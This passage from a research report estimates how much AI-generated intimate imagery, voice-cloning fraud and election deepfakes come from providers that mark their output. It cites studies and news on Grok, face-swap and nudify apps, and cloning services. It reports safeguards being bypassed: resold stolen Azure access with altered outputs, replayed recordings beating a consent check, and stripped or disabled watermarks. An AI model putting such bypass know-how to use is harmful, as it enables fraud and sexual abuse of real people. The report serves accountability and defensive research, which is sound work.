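The definitions behind the 65% and 3% in the last row differ too much for the figures to show a fall. Fontana and colleagues have no sample from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. Their data do show that the safeguards kept failing. Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks and exceeded 4% of the image conversations on several days.

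The safeguards may have failed because they recognised bikinis but missed other ways of sexualising someone. About 60% of the successful requests were for more revealing clothing and 54% were for a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit (a request could be for both), while only 5% were for swimwear. But users may always have asked for a wide range of outfits, and nobody has published a similar breakdown for January to compare.

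The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. Private individuals made up 23% of the people targeted, but this figure is rough. A model sorted the targets into private individuals, celebrities, content creators and other groups, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 52% of the time.

Other tests after the restrictions gave mixed results. Reuters found that Grok would still sexualise people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a US watchdog group, later tried to use Grok's phone app to undress fictional women, but it refused.

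X gave outside researchers little help in measuring this. It refused Fontana and colleagues' request for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, so they collected the data through their own accounts. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, also says that X blocked its work on sexual AI images. Marsh, who heads the group's technical research, says in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok.

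### What regulators have decided

Almost a year later, neither of the two main investigations in Europe has produced a finding against X. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left the company that runs X as the only target.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that on 14 October the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X. X fixed this flaw, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

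The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act in early 2026, and Vergnolle still treats it as open in an article dated 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under that law mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

X changed its policy within two weeks of Musk's post, long before any regulator could have reached a decision, but the threat of enforcement may have contributed. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations before or soon after the second restriction, and Indonesia had blocked Grok. The effect of this pressure can't be separated from that of the public outcry at the same time.

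### Grok's marks and the coverage share

Nobody has published a test of the marks on Grok's images from the surge. The file tests before and after it both found marks in Grok's output, so the January files probably had at least ordinary metadata when Grok generated them. Copies saved from X may have had none, because X removes metadata on upload.

In the original threads, though, a mark would have added almost nothing. Grok's account posted the pictures under its own name, often directly below a request to undress someone, so anyone reading the thread knew they were synthetic. One woman replied to a picture of herself by demanding that it be deleted immediately because she had not given permission, and labeling it as fake would not have addressed that complaint.

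The episode also shows how quickly C can change. Suppose that in an ordinary month marking providers account for 50,000 NCII images and all other tools for 2 million, which makes C 2.4%. If a tenth of the 1.8 million images in the New York Times estimate were non-consensual and Grok made them all in that month, C would rise to 10%, or to 32% if half were. Once the company restricted the feature, C would fall back towards 2.4%, although no marking rule had changed and no offender had switched tools because of marks.

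The numbers for an ordinary month are invented, but the size of the swing doesn't depend much on their exact values. One decision by a large provider can change C more than years of gradual shifts among small ones. An estimate of C for NCII therefore needs to specify a date, because an average over 2026 would be inaccurate for both early January and most of the rest of the year.

### Face-swap apps

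Phone apps are another mainstream source, and most are much less visible than Grok. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They tested the 155 that both worked on their devices and let a user put any face onto any body. Of the other 265, 82 had no face-swap feature, 50 could only put faces onto the developer's own pictures, and most of the rest had disappeared from the store, failed to run or worked only with video.

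For each app, the researchers uploaded four pairs of AI-generated pictures, each pair with a clothed person's face and a nude body. The pairs covered men and women with lighter and darker skin. The researchers used only the app's normal buttons and did not try to get around any filter.

| Result | Apple | Google | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four nude swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
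| Blocked some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Blocked all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |
| Tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

Daffalla and colleagues suggest that store policy may explain the difference between Apple and Google. Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple has no such specific rule. This is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out other differences between the developers who use each store. Google's rule also doesn't guarantee that apps block this content, since more than half of the apps tested from its store allowed every swap.

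Of the 16 apps with partial protection, eight had filters that failed only on a picture pair with darker skin, and three had filters that failed only on a pair with lighter skin. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to test a filter on more than one kind of picture before calling an app safe.

None of the 155 apps advertised itself as a way to undress people, so a store reviewer who read only the descriptions would have missed the problem. Popular apps were no more likely to have filters than obscure ones. The test shows what the apps allow but doesn't measure how often customers use them this way. It is also a limited measure of NCII because the user had to supply the nude body.

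### Undressing apps in the app stores

*Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published by the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) in January 2026, reported 64 different apps that could undress someone in a picture. Google's store had 55 and Apple's had 47, with 38 in both. TTP used pictures of fictional women and counted any app that could show them nude, partly nude or in minimal clothing such as a bikini. It also counted some apps based on the templates they advertised, without generating an image.

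The apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue over their lifetimes, according to the analytics firm AppMagic. Those figures cover all uses of the apps. Many are general image or video editors, and most of their customers may never have used them to undress anyone in an image.

After the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) and the broadcaster CNBC contacted the companies, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, while TTP counted 27. Google removed 31. TTP's follow-up, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, still found such apps in both stores. TTP tried seven search terms, including "nudify", "deepfake" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results for each. Of the apps in the results, 18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could undress women or show them in scant clothing. Both stores also ran advertisements for such apps, and 31 of the apps had age ratings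 that made them available to minors.

Two apps that had produced nude images in January now produced nothing more revealing than bikinis. So exposure seems to have led at least some developers to add filters, much as it did at X.

One result from the follow-up bears on whether services resell a marking provider's output. An app in Apple's store that promised fewer restrictions told users it might send their pictures to xAI. The app complied when TTP asked it to show a fictional woman topless, although Grok's own app had refused to undress women. The Tokyo-based developer confirmed that the app used Grok, said they had not known it could produce such images, and tightened the settings. A company can therefore block abusive requests in its own app while its model still produces such images for another business's customers.

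The Tech Transparency Project did not report whether that image carried a mark from xAI, and neither group of researchers tested the apps' output for marks in general. If the face-swap apps resemble the small image apps in the 2025 file test, most are commercial providers that do not mark their output. A successful mandate would then raise C without preventing any nude swaps, unless the marks deterred users or helped someone remove the pictures.

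These developers may be difficult to reach. Of the 70 Android apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested, 13 came from developers in India, 10 from China and only 3 from the United States. A small developer abroad may not expect a fine under Article 50, so removal from Apple's or Google's store is probably a more immediate threat.

### Stolen access to Microsoft's image service

Even a provider with filters, marks and customer accounts can lose control of who uses its system. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group in US federal court over abuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses pay to use OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft, members of the group collected customers' login credentials exposed online, used them to enter the service, altered what it would produce and resold access. Some buyers made non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. In February 2025, Microsoft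 named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

The resale operation was a purpose-built abuse tool, but the images came from the servers of a company that attached C2PA metadata to its output. When calculating C, they should be counted with the marking provider's files, because a mandate would apply to the system that generated them. This doesn't depend on whether the marks would have survived, and people who break into a service to make illegal images have a strong reason to remove them.

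Stolen access also makes company logs less useful. Here, the account behind an image belonged to a customer whose credentials had been stolen, so investigators who had found the right tool would still have blamed the wrong person if they relied on the account name alone.

The case doesn't show how common this is. Microsoft kept the pictures and prompts out of its court filings to avoid spreading them, and other companies may have had similar break-ins without suing anyone. But the case does mean we can't assume that a provider contributes nothing to NCII just because its own customers can't get such images from it.

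## Voice-cloning fraud

Voice fraud is harder to study than NCII because a phone call usually leaves no evidence except the victim's memory, whereas researchers can collect NCII images from a forum and test them.

### Live calls and recordings

A fraudster can imitate someone's voice with either of two kinds of software. Text-to-speech reads a typed script in the target's voice. Voice conversion changes the fraudster's own speech into the target's voice while keeping the words and timing, so it suits live conversation better. Neither needs much recorded speech from the target. According to the survey *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), an attacker can clone a voice from less than 30 seconds of speech. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a study in which clones made with commercial tools from a few seconds of speech often fooled listeners.

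In a distress scam, the caller poses as a child or grandchild who has had an accident or is under arrest and needs money at once. A short recorded plea in the cloned voice may be enough before an accomplice takes over as the "lawyer" or "police officer", although a fraudster can also use the voice live for the whole conversation. Greek police arrested two members of a ring that allegedly cloned the voices of victims' relatives and took more than €1 million, according to Enikos' *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026).

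Fake-executive fraud usually takes longer and involves more people. On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men in the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The men have not been tried, but prosecutors allege that their group took more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). In the alleged scheme, an impostor would ask an employee for help with a confidential deal, using AI to mimic the chief executive's voice or face on calls. The employee would then be referred to a second impostor, posing as a lawyer at a well-known firm, who gave instructions for the transfer.

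*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes an attempt to defraud a New York investment firm. In October 2024, an employee received a message about a secret deal and a nondisclosure agreement. The employee authorised a $2.85 million transfer, but the firm's operations department stopped it.

It isn't clear how much of this scheme needed cloned voices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), one defendant mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script for the calls. An employee who has never heard a particular lawyer speak has nothing to compare the voice with, so an ordinary human voice could have worked. Prosecutors say the group also used AI to imitate lawyers, but they have not published the details.

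In 2024, a multinational company in Hong Kong lost $25 million after an employee joined a video conference with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong police said at the time that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance.

Investment adverts with a celebrity's cloned voice are nearly always recordings, and the files remain on social media sites, where the site's software or a researcher can test them for provenance marks. They are the most promising target for a mandate among the voice frauds, since it is doubtful whether anyone could read a mark during a phone call.

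The fourth kind of fraud targets a bank's voice check, which lets customers identify themselves by speaking. In the best-known example, a 2023 demonstration, the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account by playing clips of his voice that he had generated with ElevenLabs. The tool is known for certain, but there was no crime or loss, and a real thief would also have needed some of Cox's personal details.

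No official loss figure seems to exist for this kind of attack. The FBI reports $359.7 million in losses from account takeovers in 2025, but the alert it associates with that figure is about criminals who deceive customers by posing as the bank's support staff. They don't need to sound like anyone in particular.

Some recent cases fit none of the four kinds. Mexican authorities arrested a former state treasurer on suspicion of cloning officials' voices to extort money from judges, governors and employees of the presidency, according to Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026). In the United States, Cole (2026) reported in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* that scammers had used a clone to impersonate a specific sheriff.

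### The FBI's figures for 2025

Within the FBI's 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with total losses of $893 million, the crime types most likely to involve a cloned voice account for very different amounts:

| Crime type | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses for that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
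| Business email compromise, including fake executives | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance scams, including distress calls | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

None of these figures measures voice cloning by itself. The closest FBI figure is for distress scams, in which victims claimed losses of just over $5 million, but it is unclear from the text whether all of those complaints mentioned AI.

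The breakdown is also incomplete. The listed crime types add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million in losses. Almost 8,900 complaints and $95 million in losses have no listed type, so the true figures for some rows may be higher.

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. Analysts review complaints where appropriate, but the definition doesn't require a recording, a forensic test or the name of a tool. The bureau didn't track this label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier figure to show whether the problem is growing.

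The New York case suggests that the figure for fake executives is much too low. Prosecutors listed the losses of six companies, which Bot Mutiny totals at about $31.9 million. That is more than the $30.3 million reported in all 2025 business email complaints that mentioned AI. The periods differ and one of the six companies is British, so the two numbers don't strictly conflict. But some of the companies may have reported the fraud without realising that the voice was synthetic, or gone straight to an investigator instead of filing an online complaint.

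The FBI believes that many victims underestimate the role of AI. It points out that total investment losses were far larger than those in complaints that mention AI. The FBI may be right, but this gap doesn't establish it, because the gap would look the same if most investment scams used no AI.

Other official totals are even broader. The Consumer Federation of America cites the US Federal Trade Commission's figure of $3.5 billion in reported losses to impostor scams. That figure includes scams by text and email, and many phone impostors use their own voices.

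### When the only evidence is the victim's ear

Many accounts of cloned voices rely on what the victim heard. The title of TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* is a typical example. Nobody seems to have measured how often the victim's impression is the only evidence, but this is probably most common in distress scams, because few families record their calls.

A victim's impression that a voice was cloned is weak evidence that it was. Criminals impersonated grandchildren long before voice cloning existed, and a stranger crying on a bad line can sound like a relative to someone who is frightened. People have also now heard of voice cloning, which gives them a ready explanation for being fooled.

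When real clones are rare, even a modest rate of mistaken reports can badly distort the count of cloned-voice calls. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 distress calls use a clone and the other 900 use a human actor. If 80% of the people who heard a clone report one, and 30% of those who heard an actor do too, there will be 350 reports of cloned voices, of which 270 are wrong. Clones would seem to account for 35% of the calls instead of 10%.

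Complaint data could overstate voice cloning in family scams but understate it in fake-executive fraud. An employee who believed that the chief executive was on the line may later blame a hacked email account and never mention AI.

Not every AI voice in a scam is a clone, either. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used stock voices from a commercial service to simulate scam calls about banking, lotteries and taxes. A caller who claims to be from the tax office doesn't have to sound like a particular person. Such calls fall outside voice-cloning fraud as defined here, but a provider complying with provenance rules would still have to mark the audio.

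### Consumer Reports' test of six companies

The best evidence on how easily a fraudster could use an ordinary commercial service comes from a 2025 test by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against cloning without consent. NBC Miami reported what each company required:

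| Company | Barrier to unauthorised cloning in the test | Relevant changes since |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick-box confirming consent | Began adding SynthID watermarks in 2026 |
| Speechify | Tick-box confirming consent | None found; faced a consumer complaint in July 2026 |
| PlayHT | Tick-box confirming consent | Meta bought it in July 2025; it was due to close by the end of the year |
| Lovo | Tick-box confirming consent | None found |
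| Resemble AI | Live recording of the voice | Made its watermark the default and signed the EU's Code |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | None found |

Anyone who opened an account with one of the first four services could upload a clip from TikTok or YouTube and tick the box. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required customers to record a specific consent statement in the voice they wanted to clone. This is harder to fake, although a fraudster could generate the statement with another company's service.

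Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* describes the safeguards at five of the six companies as easy to bypass. This is consistent with the more common figure of four, since the fifth is presumably Resemble AI, whose barrier didn't work well.

The test shows what a customer could do, but not how often criminals did it. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* also notes that the sample was small, that some information came from the companies, and that not all of them replied. Consumer Reports later told a US Senate subcommittee that many of the services didn't collect identifying information from people making clones. That makes company logs less useful to investigators, because the account behind a cloned voice may be under a false name.

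The changes since the test concern marks more than consent. A brief search found no announcement that any of the four weakest companies had replaced its tick-box with a check that a fraudster would struggle to pass. Biometric Update mentions blocks on public figures' voices among the safeguards already in use. These could help against adverts that fake a celebrity's voice, but not against scams that imitate a grandchild's.

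PlayHT left the market without fixing its safeguards. Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices* that Meta had confirmed its purchase of PlayHT. Ramesh gives the closing date as 31 December 2025 in *Affected by Play AI / Play HT’s acquisition by Meta?*, a page on the website of a competitor that hoped to win PlayHT's customers.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Speechify’s Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2026) summarizes a complaint against the company that the group wrote with law students at UCLA. It describes voice cloning on the platform as "accessible and instantaneous" and urges people to ask their state attorney general to investigate. The description suggests that little had changed since the test, although it comes from a group making a case against the company.

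New voice-cloning services still launch with weak consent checks. *Alania-2* (November 2026) describes a Turkish speech system that offers two kinds of clone. For a "professional" clone, the speaker must read a text live, and software checks that the voice matches. An "instant" clone needs only the user's statement that the speaker has consented. The developers acknowledge this gap and say that they don't yet watermark the audio, although they label every response as AI-generated. On that description, Alania-2 is closer to a commercial provider that doesn't mark its audio than to one that does, and a mandate could change that.

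The six companies are also only part of the market. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) tested a way to protect recordings against cloning on commercial services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, and found that these services needed only uploaded audio to copy a speaker. It doesn't examine the companies' rules on consent, so it can't show whether a fraudster would find their services easier to use than the American ones.

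### Open-weight speech models

A fraudster can avoid these companies by running a speech model at home. Chatterbox, a model Resemble AI released in 2025, can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Qwen3-TTS, which Alibaba released in January 2026, needs about three seconds.

Their quality is close enough to that of commercial services for use in fraud. In a listening test published by Resemble AI, which makes Chatterbox, about 64% of evaluators preferred Chatterbox to ElevenLabs. The result deserves some scepticism because the company was testing its own product, and both companies have released newer models since. But small differences in quality matter less on a phone call, because an ordinary phone line removes the highest and lowest frequencies, where some flaws in synthetic speech would be audible.

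Some open-weight models watermark their output. Chatterbox does so by default, and Microsoft built both a hidden watermark and a spoken disclaimer into VibeVoice, another 2025 model. Someone who controls the software can disable these features, so they will mostly catch users who don't know or don't care about them. Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice's code within weeks because people were using it in ways the company hadn't intended, but by then others had copies.

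Default watermarks make it harder to tell which provider group a clip came from. If a fraudster runs Resemble AI's open-weight model Chatterbox without changing it, the audio carries the company's watermark even though the company never handled the file. An investigator who found the watermark might wrongly conclude that the fraudster used Resemble AI's hosted service. For the coverage share, the clip belongs in the open-weight group because the fraudster could have left it unmarked.

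### Real-time disguises for fraud rings

Large fraud operations can also buy software that changes the caller's face and voice during a video call. The software tracks the caller's expressions through a webcam and draws them on another face, and it converts the caller's speech into another voice a fraction of a second at a time. It then feeds the altered video and sound into an ordinary calling app as if they came from the caller's camera and microphone.

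Organised fraud groups are a ready market for deepfake software. According to the FBI, organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams against Americans, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to these scams in 2025. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime warned in 2024 that vendors were offering deepfake software to fraud groups in the region. That October, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that had taken about $46 million. Police said the group used deepfakes to appear as attractive women on video calls.

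The women in that scam were invented characters, so the group didn't need to copy a real person. The same is probably true of much romance and investment fraud, in which the victim has never met the person on the screen. Such a service can therefore matter to the fraud economy while contributing little to voice cloning in the strict sense.

Vendors that sell to criminals build their tools for abuse and are unlikely to apply provenance marks. As with undressing sites, their software may well use open-weight models, but checking would require a seized copy. Ordinary businesses also sell live voice changers, for example to gamers and streamers, and fraudsters could use those instead.

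### Frauds in which someone has confirmed the tool

A brief search found no voice-cloning fraud in which a company, court or forensic laboratory had publicly confirmed the tool. It covered seven prominent cases, the first three of which come from a list in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats*:

| Case | Voice or face that the criminals imitated | Reported or alleged loss | Provider group |
|---|---|---|---|
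| British energy company, 2019 | German chief executive | $243,000 | Unknown |
| Bank in the UAE and Hong Kong, 2020 | Company director | $35 million | Unknown |
| Multinational in Hong Kong, 2024 | Chief financial officer and colleagues | $25 million | Unknown |
| New York indictment, 2024–2026 | Chief executives and lawyers | More than $129 million | Unknown |
| Greek ring, 2026 | Victims' relatives | More than €1 million | Unknown |
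| Mexican extortion case, 2026 | Public officials | "Substantial amounts" | Unknown |
| American sheriff, 2026 | The sheriff | Not established | Unknown |

All seven cases therefore fall in the unknown share. In the earlier formula, k is 0 and u is 1, so C could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The cases also come from press coverage, so they are not a representative sample.

The New York case accounts for roughly two thirds of the known losses in the table. If the group used one tool throughout and a trial revealed which one, the range for C by money lost would shrink from 100 percentage points to about 32. The range by number of cases would shrink only to about 86.

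A watermark could not have settled that case, even if investigators had recordings of every call, because the alleged scheme ended in February 2026 and ElevenLabs' audio from before June carries no SynthID watermark. Bot Mutiny notes that the Justice Department's announcement doesn't identify the technology or explain how the imitation worked. Prosecutors may know more than they have published.

The 2024 Biden robocall, the best-known fake voice whose probable tool has been identified, was an election deepfake, not a financial fraud. It was also unusually easy to study because the same recording reached many phones and researchers could get a copy.

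Security companies sometimes say that criminals prefer commercial voice tools to open-weight ones. This is plausible because the commercial services are easy to use, several required only a ticked box in 2025, and a fraudster who makes a few calls a week has little reason to set up a model at home. But a hosted service can close an account or give its logs to the police. Biometric Update reports that ElevenLabs was one of the few to charge for a clone, which would leave a payment record unless the fraudster used a stolen card.

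The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the simulated scam calls in *Can You Tell It's AI?*. The researchers tried speech systems from OpenAI, ElevenLabs, Google and Amazon before choosing PlayHT. They found OpenAI's and ElevenLabs' voices natural, but the systems gave them too little control over pauses and intensity. The comparison can't show which group criminals prefer, because it included no open-weight model and the researchers prioritized keeping the calls consistent for an experiment, which a criminal wouldn't care about.

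A security firm that has recordings of real scam calls could easily test the claim by submitting them to the detectors that ElevenLabs and Resemble AI now offer. It could then publish how many recordings matched and how many were too short or too damaged to check. For calls made since the summer of 2026, even a few dozen matches in a known number of recordings would give C its first lower bound above zero.

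## Election deepfakes

Election deepfakes usually leave better evidence than scam calls, because their makers want many people to see them and fact-checkers can normally get a copy. But the best-known counts of these deepfakes record who was behind each item or what it was for, not which tool was used to make it.

### What researchers have counted

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world, collected by the magazine WIRED. They found an intent to deceive in 39. The other 39 included parodies, translated speeches and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Some of the 78 were chatbots' wrong answers to voters' questions rather than deepfakes. One video on WIRED's list turned out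 to feature a hired actor and no AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for example with a photo editor or a voice actor, and every estimate was a few hundred dollars or less. They conclude that AI has not fundamentally changed political misinformation. Their estimates only partly support this conclusion, because they cover single items from 2024, and a few hundred dollars is still hundreds of times the price of some AI fakes. Someone who wants 50 versions of a clip by the evening may also be unable to hire anyone to make them.

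The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organisation, found 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. According to *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, by the civil society alliance CIVICUS, India and the United States had the most, with 30 each. CIVICUS describes all 215 as disinformation, but it also reports that 38% of those involving national parties and candidates were beneficial, so the total probably covers AI use in general.

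The original source was unknown in 46% of the incidents, or about 99, meaning that nobody had identified the person or group behind the content. The share with an unknown tool could be well above or below 46%, because a party can publish a video under its own name without revealing the software, and an anonymous account can post an image with a Gemini logo in the corner. The 46% figure is therefore not a reliable value for u in the formula for C.

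*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* counted images instead of incidents. Its detector flagged 11,005 of 187,778 election-related image posts, or 5.86%, as synthetic. The rate was 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. On 1,220 hand-checked images, the detector recognised 77.9% of the synthetic ones and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real ones. If those error rates held for the whole collection, about 1,400 of the flagged images were real, and the true share of synthetic images was about 6.6%.

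Many of these images were not deepfakes in the usual sense either. An AI model sorted the flagged posts by apparent intent and classed 49.4% as benign or non-political, and many of the non-political ones were simple logo edits. Synthetic images drew only 0.5% of all views on X, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. Realistic fabricated pictures were less common than other kinds of harmful political image but drew more views. The detector could not identify which generator made an image, so the study does not narrow the range for C.

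### The Biden robocall

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a clone of Joe Biden's voice. Biden was not on the ballot, and supporters were asking people to write in his name. The call told voters not to join the write-in campaign and to "save your vote" for the general election. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) describes it as the first known use of voice cloning at significant scale to deter Americans from voting.

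The security company Pindrop compared a recording of the call with the output of more than a hundred speech systems and judged ElevenLabs' by far the most likely match. ElevenLabs then reportedly suspended an account. Meanwhile, state officials traced the calls through the phone network to a telemarketing company in Texas. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, later admitted commissioning the scheme. PolitiFact reports that a New Orleans street magician made the audio for him, which took 20 minutes and cost $1.

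The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, fined Kramer $6 million for faking the number that appeared on voters' phones. That is illegal whether or not a call uses AI. A phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also charged Kramer with 13 felonies, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

If the attribution is right, the robocall counts towards C, because ElevenLabs is now a marking provider. ElevenLabs did not begin adding SynthID watermarks until 2026, but a watermark on the call would probably have changed little. Voters could not have checked for one over the phone. It would have strengthened the attribution, but Pindrop reached that within a few days without a watermark, and the tool's name did not identify who had ordered the calls.

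### Foreign influence operations

The International Panel on the Information Environment identified foreign actors, including Russian and Chinese ones, in about 43 of its incidents (20%). Public reports on such operations seldom name the image, voice or video tools used. In 2024, however, the security firm Recorded Future studied videos from a Russian operation that tried to weaken Western support for Ukraine. ElevenLabs' classifier identified some of the voice-overs as made with the company's tools. In 2025 the research groups Reset Tech and Check First examined another pro-Russian operation, and a forensic classifier attributed some of its images to Flux.

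The ElevenLabs match is more useful than the Flux match for estimating C because it points to a hosted service, and so to a provider that marks its output. The Flux match does not, because home users and unrelated websites also run Flux models.

AI companies can also identify operations from their own records. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their copy. This foreign operation is confirmed to have used a marking provider's tool, but its known output was text, so it doesn't belong in a count of synthetic media.

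### Campaigns that use AI under their own names

Some politicians have no reason to hide that they use AI. In 2025 Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York published an AI-generated video of Cuomo. Robinson, a fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, writes that the campaign did not intend viewers to think the footage was real. AI-generated attack ads are more contentious, and American campaigns ran them on a larger scale than before in the 2026 midterms.

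The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a running list of ads that AI had at least partly generated or enhanced. The figures below come from the group's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures come from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

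| 2026 | AI ads identified | Estimated spending | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | More than 70% |

After the election, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending on these ads totaled $187 million and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Deck calls this more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle. That implies a 2024 total of less than about $62,000, so the increase probably reflects both real growth and how few such ads anyone identified in 2024. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, cites a media-tracking firm's estimate of $10 billion or more for all campaign advertising, which would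 make the AI-generated share less than 2%.

The growing share of ads without a disclaimer is also hard to interpret. The researchers found ads through news reports, their own viewing and searches for AI disclaimers. Those searches are more likely to find ads with disclaimers, so the earliest list may have overrepresented them. All the counts omit ads whose AI content nobody noticed.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. The Express Tribune (2026) describes an ad by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which a synthetic Talarico reads out social media posts the real Talarico wrote years earlier. The words "AI-generated" appear in small type in a lower corner. In an ad from his opponent, Ken Paxton, a synthetic Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis, and a notice about AI appears only after 20 seconds. Dale Leal notes that this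 ad also uses Talarico's past remarks.

These two ads show why counts of harmful deepfakes differ so much. Both use real quotes in scenes that never happened, and both disclose the use of AI, though not prominently. A researcher counting fabricated footage of candidates would include them, but might leave them out if counting only false statements.

The group Citizens for Sanity also ran AI ads about Talarico, which had roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by late June, according to PolitiFact. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so the ban did not cover these ads. Late in the campaign, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) described AI ads featuring defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

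None of these accounts names the software. The disclaimers don't fill this gap, because they are visible labels for viewers and need not identify the tool. More than 30 states had passed laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026, but *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) mentions only a few, such as Colorado and Washington, that also require a label in the metadata.

Some of the ads may carry provenance marks anyway. California has required large image and video generators to embed hidden disclosures since 2 August 2026, and several large providers did so earlier. So a campaign that used one of these generators this autumn probably downloaded marked footage. Editing it into a 30-second ad could easily have removed the signed metadata, though a watermark might have survived. The finished ads are public, so researchers could check them for marks, but nobody seems to have published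 such a check.

### Sora and Veo

OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, both released in 2025, generate realistic video with matching speech from a written prompt. In October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked Sora to illustrate 20 false claims and got a convincing video for 16 of them. One showed an election official in Moldova destroying ballots. The test shows that a system whose provider marks its output could make election deepfakes, but not that people were using it to make them.

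A brief search found no election video from 2025 or 2026 that anyone had traced to Sora or Veo. Traced examples may well exist, because both tools mark their videos and fact-checkers look for the marks. So far, the firm attributions from the midterm year are for still images.

### Images that fact-checkers traced by their marks

In June 2026, after Donald Trump amplified claims that California's primary was rigged, posts on X, Facebook and Threads shared an image of a blue-haired person in front of a ballot box with a handful of papers, presenting it as evidence of fraud. *This image of blue-haired 'California voter' is AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the logo of Google's Gemini was visible in the bottom right corner and that the Gemini chatbot confirmed the image carried Google's watermark.

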